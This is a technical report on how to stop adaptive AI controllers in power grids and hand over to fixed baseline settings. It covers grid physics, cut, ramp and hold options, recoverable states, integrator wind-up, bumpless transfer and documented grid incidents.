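# Kill switches and fallback to fixed settings for adaptive AI controllers in power grids

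## Adaptive controllers in power grids and the ways to stop them

An adaptive controller in a power grid is software that has learned from data how to adjust generators, batteries, transformers or solar plants. Its policy is the rule it uses to turn measurements into control actions, and this rule may keep changing while the controller is in service. A kill switch is any manual or automatic means of removing the controller's authority over the equipment. The fallback is the plan for how the equipment is controlled afterwards. Usually a simpler conventional controller, called the baseline controller, takes over. It often uses a static configuration, which is a set of fixed settings that engineers approved in advance.

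Stopping a grid controller is itself a disturbance, because the grid may depend on what the controller was doing at that moment. The size of the disturbance depends on which quantity the controller was regulating and how fast that quantity changes.

### Frequency, voltage and line loading

Alternating current in a grid flows back and forth at a steady rate, completing 60 full cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. This frequency is nearly the same everywhere in an interconnected grid, and it tracks the balance between power produced and power consumed. When consumption runs ahead, the shortfall comes out of the energy stored in the spinning rotors of the generators. They slow down, and the frequency falls. The swing equation gives the rate:

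(2H / f₀) × df/dt = Pₘ − Pₑ − D × Δf

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, Pₘ is the mechanical power driving the generators, and Pₑ is the electrical power drawn from them, with both powers given as fractions of the system's rating. D × Δf is a small damping term. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the rotors' stored energy could supply the rated power. If a 60-hertz grid with H = 5 suddenly loses 5% of its generation, the frequency starts to fall at 0.3 hertz per second. With half the inertia, it would start to fall at 0.6 hertz per second.

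That matters because inertia is shrinking. Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect through inverters, power-electronic devices with no heavy rotor coupled to the grid. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026), a simulation study of learned frequency control, describes frequency dynamics as speeding up "from the order of seconds to hundreds of milliseconds". In the study, automatic relays start disconnecting customers at 59.4 hertz. If nothing responded, the grid in the example above would reach that frequency in two seconds with the higher inertia and in one second with the lower.

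Voltage varies by location, so the two ends of a line can have different voltage problems. It depends heavily on reactive power (measured in megavars, or Mvar), the part of the power flow that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing net work. Equipment that injects reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Shamseldein's simulation checks that voltages stay within 5% of nominal, a common band. An inverter can change its reactive power within a fraction of a second, but a transformer that has to move a mechanical switch needs seconds or minutes.

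Heat limits how much current a power line can carry, because current warms the conductor, which then sags and can be damaged. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) expresses the loading of each line as the ratio ρ of its flow to its thermal limit, so safe operation means ρ ≤ 1 on every line. Metal heats gradually, so operators often have a few minutes to reroute power. If they fail and protective relays disconnect the line, its flow moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too.

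### The controllers that already do this work

Conventional controllers handle all of this today, in layers that differ mainly in speed. The times below are typical orders of magnitude.

| Controller | What it adjusts | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Internal inverter control | Current and voltage of one device | Milliseconds |
| Droop control | Power of one generator, battery or inverter | Under a second to several seconds |
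| Automatic generation control (AGC) | Power targets of many generators | New signals every few seconds, full effect in minutes |
| Voltage regulators and capacitor banks | Transformer ratios, reactive power | Tens of seconds to minutes |
| Dispatch | Planned output and line flows | Five minutes and longer |

Droop control is a fixed proportional rule. With the common setting of 5%, a frequency change of 5% would move a unit across its whole output range, so a dip of 0.06 hertz on a 60-hertz grid (0.1%) raises its output by 2% of its rating. The unit needs no communication link to do this. Because a proportional rule acts only while an error remains, droop halts the fall in frequency but does not bring it back to target. Automatic generation control (AGC) restores the frequency. It computes an area control error, which combines the frequency deviation with the gap between scheduled and actual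 power exchanges with neighbouring grids, and adjusts the generators until the error is close to zero.

Utilities have long relied on capacitor banks and line regulators to control voltage. An engineer quoted in Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes these devices as "more mechanical — switching on and off". Even such simple devices can disturb each other. Kyushu Electric Power, a Japanese utility, illustrates this with a timeline of two regulators that act independently. The voltage shifts at the first regulator at 9:00, and it responds at 9:02. At 9:07 the second regulator responds to a voltage shift of its own. That response disturbs the first regulator, which moves again at 9:09.

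Inverters can also regulate voltage with a fixed volt-var curve, which sets how much reactive power to inject or absorb at each voltage. The curve does not account for the weather or other plants, but it is easy to test and behaves the same way every day, which makes it a natural candidate for a fallback.

### How the controller learned, and whether it acts

Learned controllers differ in when they learn, and this decides what there is to freeze.

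Some controllers train offline and then stay fixed. Malik's policy trained on a small simulated grid and then ran on a larger one without retraining. A fixed policy can be studied at length, but it can still fail in conditions that its training did not prepare it for. In Malik's tests, a learned policy with no safety check lasted 164 of 200 time steps on average in normal conditions. After a forced line outage, it typically failed within 50 steps.

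Some adaptive controllers retrain periodically. A 2020 paper, *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, describes a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company in China. The prototype combined offline training with periodic online training, and exchanged data every five minutes with the energy management system, the software operators use to watch and run the grid. In principle, engineers can test each new version of such a controller before it goes live.

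A controller that learns in service updates its policy while it controls equipment, so last week's tests may have been run on a policy that no longer exists. This kind of controller is the hardest to certify. It also benefits most from a policy lock, which stops the policy or its permissions from changing while control continues.

A learned system can advise an operator, who decides whether to follow its recommendation, or it can control equipment in a closed loop, without anyone approving each action. Shamseldein's proposed ladder of grid autonomy ranks systems by how much the software decides, so a closed-loop system can rank below one that needs human approval. AGC, which moves generators all day without human approval, is on level 1 ("assisted"), while optimised dispatch in which a person approves the settings is on level 2 ("partial"). For a kill switch, it matters more whether a person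 stands between the software and the equipment, since that person can decline to act.

### Four interventions on one solar plant

"Switching off the AI" can mean at least four different things. Take a 50-megawatt solar plant at the end of a long line, producing 40 megawatts at midday. Its export pushes the local voltage up, and with no reactive power from the plant the voltage would sit 6% above nominal, outside a 5% limit. A learned controller tells the plant's inverters to absorb 12 Mvar, which brings the voltage down to 3% above nominal. (The numbers are invented, and assume that each Mvar absorbed lowers the voltage by a quarter of a percent.)

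**Cutting off the output** stops the controller's commands from reaching the inverters. The effect depends on how the inverters treat a missing command. If they drop to zero reactive power, the voltage climbs to 6% above nominal, so the kill switch causes the violation that the controller was preventing. If they hold the last value, nothing happens at first. But the plant keeps absorbing 12 Mvar when clouds arrive and the absorption is no longer needed, and the voltage may fall too low.

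**Replacing the controller** hands the inverters to a baseline controller. One example is a volt-var curve that does nothing until the voltage is 2% above nominal and then absorbs 3 Mvar for each further percent. With this curve, the plant settles at about 7 Mvar and the voltage at about 4.3% above nominal, which is worse than the learned controller's result but still within the limit. Replacement works only if the grid is in the recoverable region, control engineers' term for the states that the baseline controller can handle when it takes over.

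**Freezing the learning** leaves the learned controller running. The plant still absorbs 12 Mvar, and the command still changes with the measurements, but the rule that computes the command from them is now fixed. People easily confuse this with holding the last output, which freezes the command itself. Freezing the learning helps when engineers suspect that recent updates are making the policy worse, because it prevents further updates, but it doesn't fix a policy that is already bad.

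**Disconnecting the equipment** opens the breaker, so the grid loses both the plant's 12 Mvar of absorption and its 40 megawatts of power. The local voltage may well fall, because the exported power was pushing it up, and the rest of the grid has to replace the missing energy. This is the right response to a short circuit inside the plant. Using it to stop a doubtful policy sacrifices a lot of generation, and doing so across hundreds of plants at once would cause a frequency problem.

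The available ways to stop a controller depend on its type. A policy that was trained offline and stays fixed has no learning to freeze. For a policy that is retrained periodically, freezing means not installing the next version. Cutting off the output of an advisory system blanks a screen but does not disturb the grid for the moment, provided that the operator can still do the job without it.

### What grid companies run in 2025 and 2026

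The strongest example of a learned controller in regular service comes from central Japan. In *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control*, Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki (2026) describe a system that their company, Chubu Electric Power Grid, has run in the Nagano region since 16 May 2023. Power there travels a long way from large plants, and growing solar output has made the voltage fluctuate more. The older method used voltage setpoints calculated for the most severe conditions, which left little room to adjust the generators' own voltage. It therefore relied mostly on transformer taps and reactive power devices, which switched increasingly often and risked raising maintenance costs.

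Chubu's engineers took a year of historical grid data and calculated the best settings for all of this equipment, including generators. They then trained AI models on the results. In service, the models receive live grid data and return settings. *Study of AI Based Power System Control Method* (Banno, Takano and colleagues, 2019), from Toshiba and Chubu Electric, had earlier examined AI-based control of the same corridor in simulation.

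It is harder to tell whether the system changes settings without an operator's approval. Fukuzawa and colleagues write that operators achieve optimal voltage control "with the assistance of AI", which could describe a system that recommends settings for approval at least as well as one that sends them directly to a transformer. It can safely be described as a learned system in operational use, but direct control is unconfirmed.

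Japanese utilities already accept remote automatic adjustment of grid equipment. Since June 2024, Kyushu Electric Power has run a central system that collects voltages, works out which regulator should move and changes its tap remotely, on a one-minute cycle. *Introduction of Grid Control System for Power Distribution System* (Terawaki and Endo, 2023), a technical report from the manufacturer Mitsubishi Electric, describes how Chubu's distribution regulators automatically receive new settings every day, computed from the previous seven days' data. Staff previously reset them by hand once or twice a year. Neither utility's system, as described, relies on a learned policy, so it remains unclear whether utilities would accept such adjustments from a learned controller.

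The clearest closed-loop example is a demonstration by Sandia, a United States government laboratory, which connected what it calls AI-driven controls to operating equipment at two sites in Lubbock, Texas, one of them a university microgrid that includes a data centre. The software coordinated inverters and other devices in real time. The team ran one day with the controller and one without, and reports that the voltage, typically about 5% above normal at the site, moved closer to its target. This is weak evidence of benefit, since weather and demand differ from day to day. The test shows that the site could run for a day without the controller, but a planned day off is a less demanding test than a sudden stop during a disturbance.

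Elsewhere, the confirmed uses of AI are advice and monitoring. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning in real-time operations as decision support that gives operators insights and recommendations. AEP Texas, a distribution utility, uses AI to forecast voltage violations and congestion, according to a conference listing, DISTRIBUTECH's *From grid visibility to predictive intelligence*. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, from the software vendor OATI, makes the operator's final authority a design principle. When six system operators from Australia, Europe and the United States shared their experience in September 2024, most were still exploring the technology, according to ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024). NERC, the North American reliability body, has since published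 a white paper on AI in real-time operations.

Chinese announcements are more ambitious and harder to classify. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) reports that Yalong River Hydropower launched an AI platform in July 2026 for a 10-gigawatt hydropower, wind and solar base in Sichuan, covering forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and trading. The company cites faster preparation, with river inflow analysis and operations planning now taking roughly 10 minutes instead of one to two hours. People's Daily Online's *China's Xiong'an New Area develops AI-based smart grid dispatching system* (2026) covers a State Grid project near Beijing. Neither account establishes that the software moves equipment without an operator's approval.

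Shamseldein calls deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, "virtually non-existent" in real control rooms, and Malik calls the use of such controllers "limited". *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, which tested learned voltage control on a detailed model of the New England grid, describes real-world application as "underexplored". The Chubu case is consistent with these reports because its models learned from settings that engineers had already calculated and didn't need trial and error on the grid.

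Shamseldein's results suggest why operators hesitate. The simulated controller, which falls back to AGC whenever a safety check rejects its proposal, cut the accumulated area control error by over 99% compared with AGC alone. But early prototypes produced jumps of a gigawatt or more in the generators' targets, until a redesign made the policy output changes to the targets instead of absolute values. The simulation also lets a generator's output move by up to 300 megawatts in a tenth of a second, far faster than real power plants can manage, so the 99% reduction is unlikely to carry over to a real fleet.

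For voltage control, a learned system is in service at Chubu, and a closed loop has run in the field at Lubbock. None of these cases confirms that a learned controller acts directly on equipment at a named utility for frequency control, utility-scale batteries or congestion. The cases include little about practice in Europe and Australia, where such controllers may exist.

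## How switching off a controller can destabilise the grid

So few learned controllers act directly on grid equipment that the evidence about stopping one comes mostly from physics, simulations and failures of conventional equipment. It points to four ways in which a single switch-off can do harm. The grid may lose power that the controller was supplying, or it may lose damping, the suppression of oscillations. It may be in a state that the baseline controller cannot bring back to normal. Or the baseline controller may start from a wrong internal value when it takes over. (The numbers in the examples are invented, and the models are much simpler than a real grid.)

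### Losing the power that the controller supplied

Suppose an adaptive controller runs a group of batteries in a 10-gigawatt, 50-hertz grid. The batteries are discharging 300 megawatts when an operator stops the controller, and they drop to zero. The grid is now 300 megawatts short. In the first instant the frequency has not moved yet, so the damping term of the swing equation is zero, and the rest of the equation gives

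initial rate of change of frequency = f₀ × ΔP / (2H)

where ΔP is the lost power as a fraction of the system's rating, here 0.03. The frequency starts to fall at about 0.19 hertz per second if H is 4 seconds, and at about 0.38 if H is 2.

Droop control on the remaining generators then halts the fall. The frequency settles below its target by

Δf = f₀ × ΔP / (1/R + D)

where R is the droop setting and D is the load damping. A load damping of 1 means that consumption falls by 1% when frequency falls by 1%. If every generator is on 5% droop and has capacity to spare, Δf is 50 × 0.03 / (20 + 1), or about 0.07 hertz. The generators pick up about 286 of the missing megawatts, and lower consumption covers the other 14.

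Halving the inertia does not change where the frequency settles, because the inertia constant does not appear in the second formula. But the frequency first dips below that level because turbines need a few seconds to respond, and with less inertia it falls further in that time. NERC's *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and BPS Reliability Needs* (2020) concludes that grids losing inertia need faster injections of energy, and names the relatively small Texas and Quebec grids as the ones affected. Batteries can inject energy quickly, so a learned battery controller would be most useful on these grids, where its sudden shutdown would also do the most harm.

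A dip of 0.07 hertz is mild, but that figure depends on the generous assumption that all the generating capacity responds. If only a fifth of it responds, 1/R falls from 20 to 4 and the frequency settles 0.3 hertz below its nominal value. Losses also add up when many devices revert to their default settings at the same time.

The effect on the grid depends on how much the batteries' output changes at the handover, not on their size. If they were supplying 300 megawatts and the baseline controller immediately orders 200, the grid loses only 100. If they were charging, stopping them would push the frequency up. Stopping an idle battery has no immediate effect. However, batteries that regulate frequency supply the most power during a disturbance, which is also when their controller's behaviour is most likely to look strange enough for someone to stop it.

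Sudden changes in reactive power can be harmful in a similar way, but they affect the local voltage. The solar plant that stopped absorbing 12 Mvar was a small example, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a very large one. The blackout began when protective devices disconnected generators, and it involved no known shutdown of a learned controller. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European transmission operators, gives this sequence. At 12:32:57 Spain lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada that had been absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose. Nineteen seconds later another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, and 928 megawatts followed within about a second across several provinces. Each loss removed more absorption and raised the voltage further. By 12:33:21 all the alternating-current lines from Spain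 to France and Morocco had disconnected.

Spain's shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could have absorbed more because they were only about 58% in use at 12:32. But operators switch them by hand and had no time to connect the rest. A fallback that needs someone to replace the missing reactive power manually would have the same weakness.

### Losing damping

In a large grid, the generators of one region can swing against those of another, somewhat like weights joined by a spring, while power surges back and forth along the lines between them. Each such oscillation has a natural frequency f and a damping ratio ζ. For small values of ζ, its amplitude after t seconds is approximately

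A(t) = A₀ × e^(−2πfζt)

The oscillation dies away if the damping ratio ζ is positive and grows if it is negative. At 0.25 hertz and a damping ratio of minus 1%, the amplitude doubles in ln 2 / (2π × 0.25 × 0.01), or about 44 seconds. A swing of 50 megawatts would reach 800 megawatts in just under three minutes if nothing intervened.

A controller can stabilise a grid that is unstable on its own by counteracting each swing. The damping from the grid and the controller roughly adds, so if the grid alone has a damping ratio of minus 1% and the controller contributes 6 percentage points, the total is a comfortable 5%. Removing the controller returns it to minus 1%.

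The loss of damping is easy to miss if a damping controller is switched off while the grid is quiet. The controller's output is then close to zero, so operators see no change until the next disturbance starts a swing. Ramping the output down slowly helps with lost power but does not replace the lost damping.

Pierre, Elliott and colleagues, in *Supervisory System for a Wide Area Damping Controller Using PDCI Modulation*, simulated a conventional controller of this kind for western North America. It measures the difference in frequency between the north and south of the grid, multiplies it by a fixed gain, and adjusts the power on a long direct-current link between them accordingly. The simulated loss of a line between British Columbia and Alberta set off a 0.25-hertz oscillation. With the controller, the oscillation halved after two cycles, a damping ratio of about 5.5%. Without it, damping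 was close to zero, and the oscillation neither grew nor noticeably weakened over seven cycles.

Pierre and colleagues point out that undamped oscillations contributed to the 1996 break-up and blackout of the western grid, and that better damping may let operators send more power along the same corridor. But if operators use this extra capacity, the power flow is stable only while the controller runs, so they should reduce the flow before switching the controller off.

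Removing an automatic response can also improve damping. Before the Iberian blackout, operators took several measures against oscillations between regions. According to the United States electricity research institute EPRI (2025), one was to switch the direct-current link between France and Spain from "AC line emulation", in which its power varies as it would on an ordinary line, to a fixed power. ENTSO-E reports that the measures damped the oscillations but also reduced the load on transmission lines, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within its operating range at that point. A change of control mode can therefore solve one problem while reducing the margin for another, so engineers need to check frequency, voltage and damping together before they approve a fallback.

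### A state that the baseline controller cannot recover

Some deviations feed themselves. In Spain, high voltage disconnected generators, and the loss of those generators raised the voltage. A minimal model of this is

dx/dt = ax + u, with u between −U and U

Here x is the deviation from the target, a is the rate at which the deviation grows on its own, u is the controller's correction, and U is the largest correction it can make. To reduce the deviation, the controller must overcome the growth term ax, which it can do only while |x| is below U/a.

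Suppose that a = 0.5 per second, the deviation is x = 3, and the equipment can tolerate deviations of up to 5. An adaptive controller with U = 2 can correct any deviation below 4, so it can hold x steady at 3 with a quarter of its strength to spare. An operator then hands control to a baseline controller with U = 1, which can correct only deviations below 2. Even with this controller at full strength, the deviation grows as 2 + e^(0.5t) and reaches the limit of 5 after 2.2 seconds. The operator has only 1.4 seconds to reverse the decision, because after that the deviation exceeds 4 and the adaptive controller can't correct it either.

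*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) defines a state as recoverable only if the baseline controller can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. The set of recoverable states depends on the baseline controller and is often smaller than the set of safe states. In the example, a deviation of 3 is safe because the equipment tolerates it, but the weaker controller cannot recover from it. An alarm that sounds only when a safety limit is crossed would therefore come too late.

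Damare and colleagues use a barrier certificate to check that a state is recoverable without trying it. The certificate is a function h(x) that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall from positive to negative while the baseline controller is running. The baseline controller can therefore safely take over wherever h is positive. For the weaker controller in the example, h = 4 − x² works, and it is positive for deviations below 2. If the controller always pushes back at full strength, h changes at the rate |x| × (2 − |x|), which is never negative in that range, so the deviation cannot cross the boundary.

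The study applies its method to a microgrid, a small local grid, in a real-time simulator. A neural network trained by trial and error controls the voltage, and a droop controller serves as the baseline. The calculation covers grids with up to three energy sources. Its proof is about a model of the grid, so its reliability depends on how accurate the model is. The calculation is also conservative, because a certificate may cover only part of the region from which the grid can recover.

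The region can also change. A nearly empty battery has a smaller U when it needs to discharge, and losing a line may increase a. Both changes bring the boundary closer. If neither controller acts for d seconds during the handover, the deviation grows uncorrected and the boundary shrinks from U/a to (U/a) × e^(−ad). With the weaker controller and a one-second gap, it shrinks from 2 to about 1.2. A study's conclusion that the baseline can cope during one hour may therefore be wrong for the next.

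### A standby controller that has wound up

Even a baseline controller that is strong enough can cause trouble if it starts from the wrong place. Many conventional controllers, AGC among them, contain an integrator. It adds up the error over time and keeps increasing the correction as long as any error remains:

output = Kₚ × e + (1/T) × ∫ e dt

Here e is the error, Kₚ sets how strongly the controller responds to the present error, and T sets how quickly the integral builds up. ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019) gives typical values of T between 50 and 200 seconds for continental Europe's load-frequency controllers, which do the same job as AGC.

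In normal operation, the growing correction reduces the error, so the integral stops growing. On standby, the controller's output is not applied, so the error does not respond to it. The integral may then keep growing for as long as the controller receives measurements, an effect engineers call wind-up.

Suppose an adaptive controller has raised generation by 200 megawatts and leaves a small error of 20 megawatts. A standby AGC with T = 100 seconds also starts at 200 megawatts and receives the same measurements for ten minutes. Its integral grows by 20 × 600 / 100, or 120 megawatts. If it then takes over, it commands an increase of 320 megawatts when only 220 is needed. Ignoring the proportional term and the generators' delay, the surplus of 100 megawatts takes almost four minutes to shrink to 10.

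Real power plants take minutes to follow automatic generation control (AGC) signals, so operators might notice the incorrect signal before the plants produce the full surplus. An inverter would produce it in a fraction of a second.

European operators guard against a related problem. Their load-frequency controllers have a frozen mode, in which the output stays constant while the controller keeps calculating the area control error. ENTSO-E recommends that operators consider resetting the integral when the controller returns to normal mode, so that it does not send orders unrelated to the current imbalance. The recommendation concerns conventional controllers, but the same precaution is needed when a baseline controller takes over from a learned one after weeks on standby.

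Resetting the integral to zero can cause a shortfall. In the example, the AGC's output would start near zero, and the grid would lose most of the 200 megawatts that the adaptive controller had been supplying. Setting the integral so that the AGC starts near 200 megawatts, a form of bumpless transfer, avoids both the surplus and the loss.

### When leaving the controller on is worse

Leaving a doubtful controller running can also destabilise the grid, because a controller with enough authority to keep the grid stable has enough to disturb it. If the 300-megawatt battery controller stops, the grid loses 300 megawatts, but if it malfunctions and orders the same batteries to charge at full power, the grid loses 600 and the frequency starts to fall twice as fast. A controller that varies its output in time with a natural oscillation of the grid can do damage with much less power.

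A conventional controller at a gas-fired power plant in Florida set off a grid oscillation on 11 January 2019. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) traces the event to a bad connection on a voltage sensor. The false measurement made it appear that a steam turbine was receiving more power from its steam than it was delivering as electricity, so the controller closed the turbine's valves to prevent it from overspeeding. The apparent mismatch then vanished and the controller reopened the valves, which brought the mismatch back. This cycle repeated about every four seconds.

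That rhythm happened to match a natural oscillation of the eastern grid at about 0.25 hertz. The turbine's output swung by about 200 megawatts from peak to trough, and operators observed swings of about 50 megawatts as far away as New England. The oscillation lasted about 18 minutes and died away after the plant's superintendent decided to shut the turbine down.

The response was slow partly because the plant's operators, with several alarms sounding, could not see the one that would have explained the moving valves. Control rooms elsewhere noticed the swings fairly quickly but could not find the source, and the hotline between them was out of order. Operators took some generating units off automatic generation control (AGC) to try to fix the problem, but switching off the wrong controller adds a disturbance and leaves the faulty one running. NERC found that when one operator took units off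 AGC, it did nothing to reduce the oscillation.

An operator looking only at the frequency trace could easily confuse the two dangers and choose the wrong remedy. The Florida oscillation had the same frequency as the one in Pierre and colleagues' simulation, and its measured damping was also close to zero. In Florida, however, the grid's own damping was good, and the low reading came from a machine that kept driving the oscillation. The remedy there was to remove a controller, whereas in the simulation it was to add one.

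A faulty controller can also disturb the grid without causing an obvious failure. On 9 January 2019, a telecommunication line between Austria and Germany failed, and the power measurements for four cross-border lines froze at their last values. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) reports that the load-frequency controller of TenneT Germany, a transmission operator, kept using the frozen values, which produced an error of up to 1,000 megawatts. The frequency of the whole continental grid was about 0.03 hertz too low on average for 44 hours.

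Nobody noticed until the next morning. Even then, TenneT's area control error looked normal because the controller was calculating it from the same frozen values. When staff phoned their neighbours to compare cross-border values, those also appeared to match. They found the fault on 11 January by comparing the controller's inputs with measurements from other locations.

By then, the low frequency had already coincided, on the evening of 10 January, with a dip that occurs routinely when power plants change their schedules on the hour. The frequency fell to 49.808 hertz, and France automatically disconnected about 1.7 gigawatts of industrial demand. Almost all of the fast reserve was in use, and according to ENTSO-E the grid could not have withstood another large disturbance without further measures such as disconnecting customers. ENTSO-E's follow-up report, *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations*,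 says that such a deviation is usually small and harmless on its own but becomes a threat when combined with other events. A lack of visible harm is therefore a poor reason to leave a suspect controller running.

### Which danger is greater

The harm from switching off a controller comes immediately or at the next disturbance. Leaving a faulty controller running lets the damage continue, and perhaps grow, while operators look for a better moment to switch it off. Waiting is worthwhile only if that moment is likely to come and if the controller does less harm in the meantime than the wait avoids.

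A risk assessment should start with how much the grid currently depends on the controller, measured in megawatts, megavars and damping, and compare that with what other equipment can supply. At 21:02 on 10 January 2019, for example, continental Europe had almost no fast reserve left, so losing the contribution of a properly working controller would have been far more dangerous than at a quieter time.

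When to hand over also depends on whether the grid is inside the recoverable region and which way it is moving. If it is inside and the faulty controller is driving it towards the boundary, waiting may lose the only chance of a safe handover. If it is already outside, an immediate handover will fail. In the earlier example, with a deviation of 3, the adaptive controller could push at full strength for 1.4 seconds to bring the deviation below 2, and the weaker baseline controller could then take over. Waiting makes sense in that case only if the adaptive controller can still be trusted to push in the right direction. Otherwise, other equipment has to provide the strength that the baseline controller lacks.

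Switching to a baseline controller can fix a problem caused by the policy, but not one caused by a sensor that both controllers use. In that case, the switch only adds a disturbance. TenneT's case shows how long it can take to find this out. The decision to switch is much easier if the baseline controller has its own measurements or needs fewer of them.

The last question is how much time there is to answer the others. Staff at the Florida plant had 18 minutes and used all of them. In Spain, 24 seconds passed between the loss of generation in Granada and the opening of the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. No control room could have worked through these questions in that time. For events that fast, engineers have to settle the answers in advance and build them into an automatic switch.

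## Cutting off, ramping down or holding the controller's output

An automatic switch needs rules for when and how to withdraw the controller's output. An immediate cut removes the output in one step. A controlled ramp moves it over seconds or minutes to zero or to the value the baseline controller would set. A hold keeps sending the last value for a limited time in case the controller or its measurements come back.

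No utility appears to have published a record of withdrawing a learned controller's output in an emergency. The evidence comes from control theory, machinery practice and one well-documented conventional controller in western North America. (The numbers in the worked examples are again invented.)

### Cut, ramp and hold

Immediately cutting off the batteries that were discharging 300 megawatts into a 10-gigawatt grid starts the frequency falling at about 0.19 hertz per second. With a 30-second ramp, the grid loses 10 megawatts each second. Turbines can almost keep pace, so the frequency falls to its new level with little or no dip below it. But that level is still about 0.07 hertz below the target, because a ramp does not reduce the power that other equipment has to supply. To avoid this deviation too, the ramp must last as long as automatic generation control (AGC) needs, which is minutes,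 or end at a baseline controller's value close to 300 megawatts.

The error from holding the output grows as the grid changes, so a reasonable time limit is the error that engineers can tolerate divided by the rate at which the correct output changes. Suppose clouds move over the 50-megawatt solar plant and the need for absorption falls from 12 Mvar to zero in five minutes, or 2.4 Mvar per minute. Each Mvar changes the voltage by a quarter of a percent, so holding the output adds 0.6% to the voltage error each minute. If a 1% error is acceptable, the hold can last 100 seconds. A controller that damps a 0.25-hertz oscillation has to reverse its output every two seconds, so holding its last value becomes useless almost immediately.

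The time limit on a hold needs a timer that works even when nobody notices the hold. In January 2019, TenneT Germany's frozen measurements were in effect a hold without a timer and distorted the frequency of continental Europe for almost two days.

Builders of industrial machines face a similar choice, and they usually describe it using the stop categories in IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), international standard 60204-1. The drive manufacturer JVL repeats the standard's definitions in a product manual. Category 0 is "stopping by immediate removal of power to the machine actuators", the parts that move the machine. Category 1 is a controlled stop in which the actuators lose power only once the machine has stopped. Category 2 is a controlled stop in which the actuators keep their power, according to Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1*.

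An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, and it overrides all other functions. According to the glossary entry *Stop Category* by the component maker wenglor, category 2 is only for changing operating modes and is not for use in dangerous situations. In a category 1 stop on the IRC5 robot controller, the motors brake the robot and the power goes off after about a second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of the controller's manual.

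An immediate cut resembles category 0, and a ramp followed by disconnection resembles category 1. A ramp that leaves the equipment energised is closest to category 2. Holding the last value has no counterpart, because a machine still running at its last speed has not stopped. Stopping a machine also usually makes it safe, but a grid has no equivalent standstill, and zero may be the most dangerous output for a controller. Engineers can use the category names, but they still have to work out what the grid loses in each case.

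### Bumpless transfer

When a baseline controller takes over, its command replaces the adaptive controller's. If the two differ, the command sent to the equipment jumps. Bumpless transfer makes the two commands equal at the moment of handover and lets any difference return gradually.

For a baseline controller with an integrator, such as AGC, the method works as follows.

1. On standby, the baseline controller receives the usual measurements and also the live output, meaning the power that the equipment is actually delivering.
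2. In every control cycle, it adjusts its integral so that its own output stays close to the live one. Engineers call this tracking.
3. When the switch operates, tracking stops and the equipment starts to follow the baseline controller, whose command is almost the same as the previous one.
4. The integral then responds only to the error, and the output moves to the baseline controller's own solution at its normal speed.

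A common rule for the second step is

dI/dt = e/T + (u_live − u_standby)/T_track

where I is the integral part of the standby output, e is the error and T is the integration time, as before. The last term pulls the standby output u_standby towards the live output u_live, and T_track sets how strongly. With a constant error, the remaining gap settles at e × T_track / T. The standby AGC in the earlier example, with an error of 20 megawatts and T = 100 seconds, drifted 120 megawatts in ten minutes. With tracking and T_track = 5 seconds, the gap is 1 megawatt.

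The standby controller has to track the measured live output. If the adaptive controller orders 300 megawatts but the batteries can deliver only 250, a standby controller that tracks the order will start 50 megawatts too high.

A fixed curve has no integral to adjust, and its output depends only on the present measurement. Switching to it abruptly can break a voltage limit even where the curve is an adequate fallback. At the solar plant, the learned controller absorbs 12 Mvar and holds the voltage 3% above nominal. At that voltage, the volt-var curve sets absorption at only 3 Mvar. If the inverters jump to that value, the voltage rises to 5.25% above nominal and breaks the 5% limit before the curve can react, although the voltage would eventually have settled at a harmless 4.3%.

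The remedy is to add the difference between the two commands, here 9 Mvar, as a temporary offset and fade it out. At the handover, the curve's 3 Mvar and the offset add up to the 12 Mvar that the plant was already absorbing. As the offset shrinks, the voltage rises smoothly from 3% to 4.3% without reaching the limit.

Both techniques depend on the last output being good. If the adaptive controller was wrong by 300 megawatts, a standby controller that tracked it perfectly starts with the same error, and with an integration time of 100 seconds it may take minutes to recover. A safer design stops the tracking when a fault is suspected and starts the standby controller from a value recorded earlier, or limits how far tracking can move its output.

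### The Pacific DC Intertie damping controller

The damping controller that Pierre and colleagues simulated is probably the best public example of these functions in hardware. Sandia, Montana Tech and the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the north-western United States, developed it for the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line between Oregon and southern California. It is a fixed-gain controller whose rule came from engineering analysis rather than learning and does not change in service. Its record is therefore evidence about withdrawing a controller's output, but not about how learned policies behave.

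The control law is

ΔP(t) = K × [f_north(t − τ₁) − f_south(t − τ₂)]

Here ΔP is the power that the controller adds to the line's scheduled flow, K is the gain in megawatts per millihertz, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the delays in receiving the two measurements. When the north runs faster than the south, the controller sends more power south, which slows the northern generators and reduces the load on the southern ones. A filter largely limits the controller's action to oscillations between 0.2 and 1 hertz. *Design and Implementation of a Wide-Area Damping Controller*, by Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues, gives the controller's normal limit as 125 megawatts in either direction, on a line rated at 3,220 megawatts. With a gain of 9 megawatts per millihertz, a frequency difference of about 14 millihertz reaches that limit.

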